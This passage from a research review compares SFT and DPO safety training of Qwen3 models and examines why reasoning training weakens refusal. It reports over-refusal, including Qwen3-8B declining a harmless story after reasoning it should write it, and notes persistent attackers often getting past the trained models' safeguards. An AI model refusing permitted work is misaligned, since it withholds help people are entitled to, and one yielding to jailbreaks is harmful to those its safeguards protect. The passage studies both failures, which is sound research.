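| Qwen3-14B | SFT | 5.7% | 19.1% | 28% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT, then DPO | 5.7% | 18.1% | 51% | 64% |

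SFT produced nearly all the improvement in safety, but over-refusal was much higher than with the guideline in the prompt. DPO lowered over-refusal by one percentage point in each model. It made no consistent difference to safety on WildJailbreak, and it removed most of the protection against adaptive framing that SFT had given the 14B model. An attacker who keeps trying still often succeeds against all the trained models.

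SFT worked here with 400 examples chosen without a probe. The models and data differ from those in Yin's study, but this result makes it more important to compare Yin's 700 examples with randomly chosen ones.

After SFT, Qwen3-8B refused the drug dialogue. It also made the opposite mistake on a harmless story request, reasoning that it should write the story and then declining. The DPO version wrote the story. Wang and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation may make answers follow the reasoning more consistently, but they base this on selected examples and didn't measure how often reasoning and answer disagreed.

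### Why training on reasoning might weaken refusal

Yan's group found that teaching models to reason can make them less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions, and the rate of harmful answers rose by about five percentage points on average. When they kept the maths text but asked the models only to copy information from it, the rate barely changed. Something about learning to reason seems to have caused the rise, more than the maths text did.

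The team also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite solutions to include mental shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first idea without checking it. Training on these raised the rate of harmful answers by about 15 points on average, compared with about 2 points for solutions of similar length without the shortcuts. A model that learns to look for reasons to proceed may also look for reasons to answer a harmful request.

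The researchers identified neurons associated with refusal and switched them off. Harmful answers rose by 13 points. Maths accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with 7 when they switched off random neurons. If refusal and maths share neurons, training for one could disturb the other. The team's measure of this overlap tracked the loss of safety during training closely in Qwen3-4B (correlation 0.89) but only weakly in Phi-3.5-Mini (0.30), so the overlap is at best a partial explanation.

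It also doesn't explain the suppression heads. Yan's experiments concern neurons in MLP blocks after short training runs on maths, while Yin's group found attention heads in finished reasoning models. Yin's results identify a step at which some of these models fail, but they don't explain why training on reasoning would produce heads that lower refusal at that step. The heads may have existed before the reasoning training. Researchers could check by tracing them through OLMo 3's checkpoints, from the base model to the final Think model.
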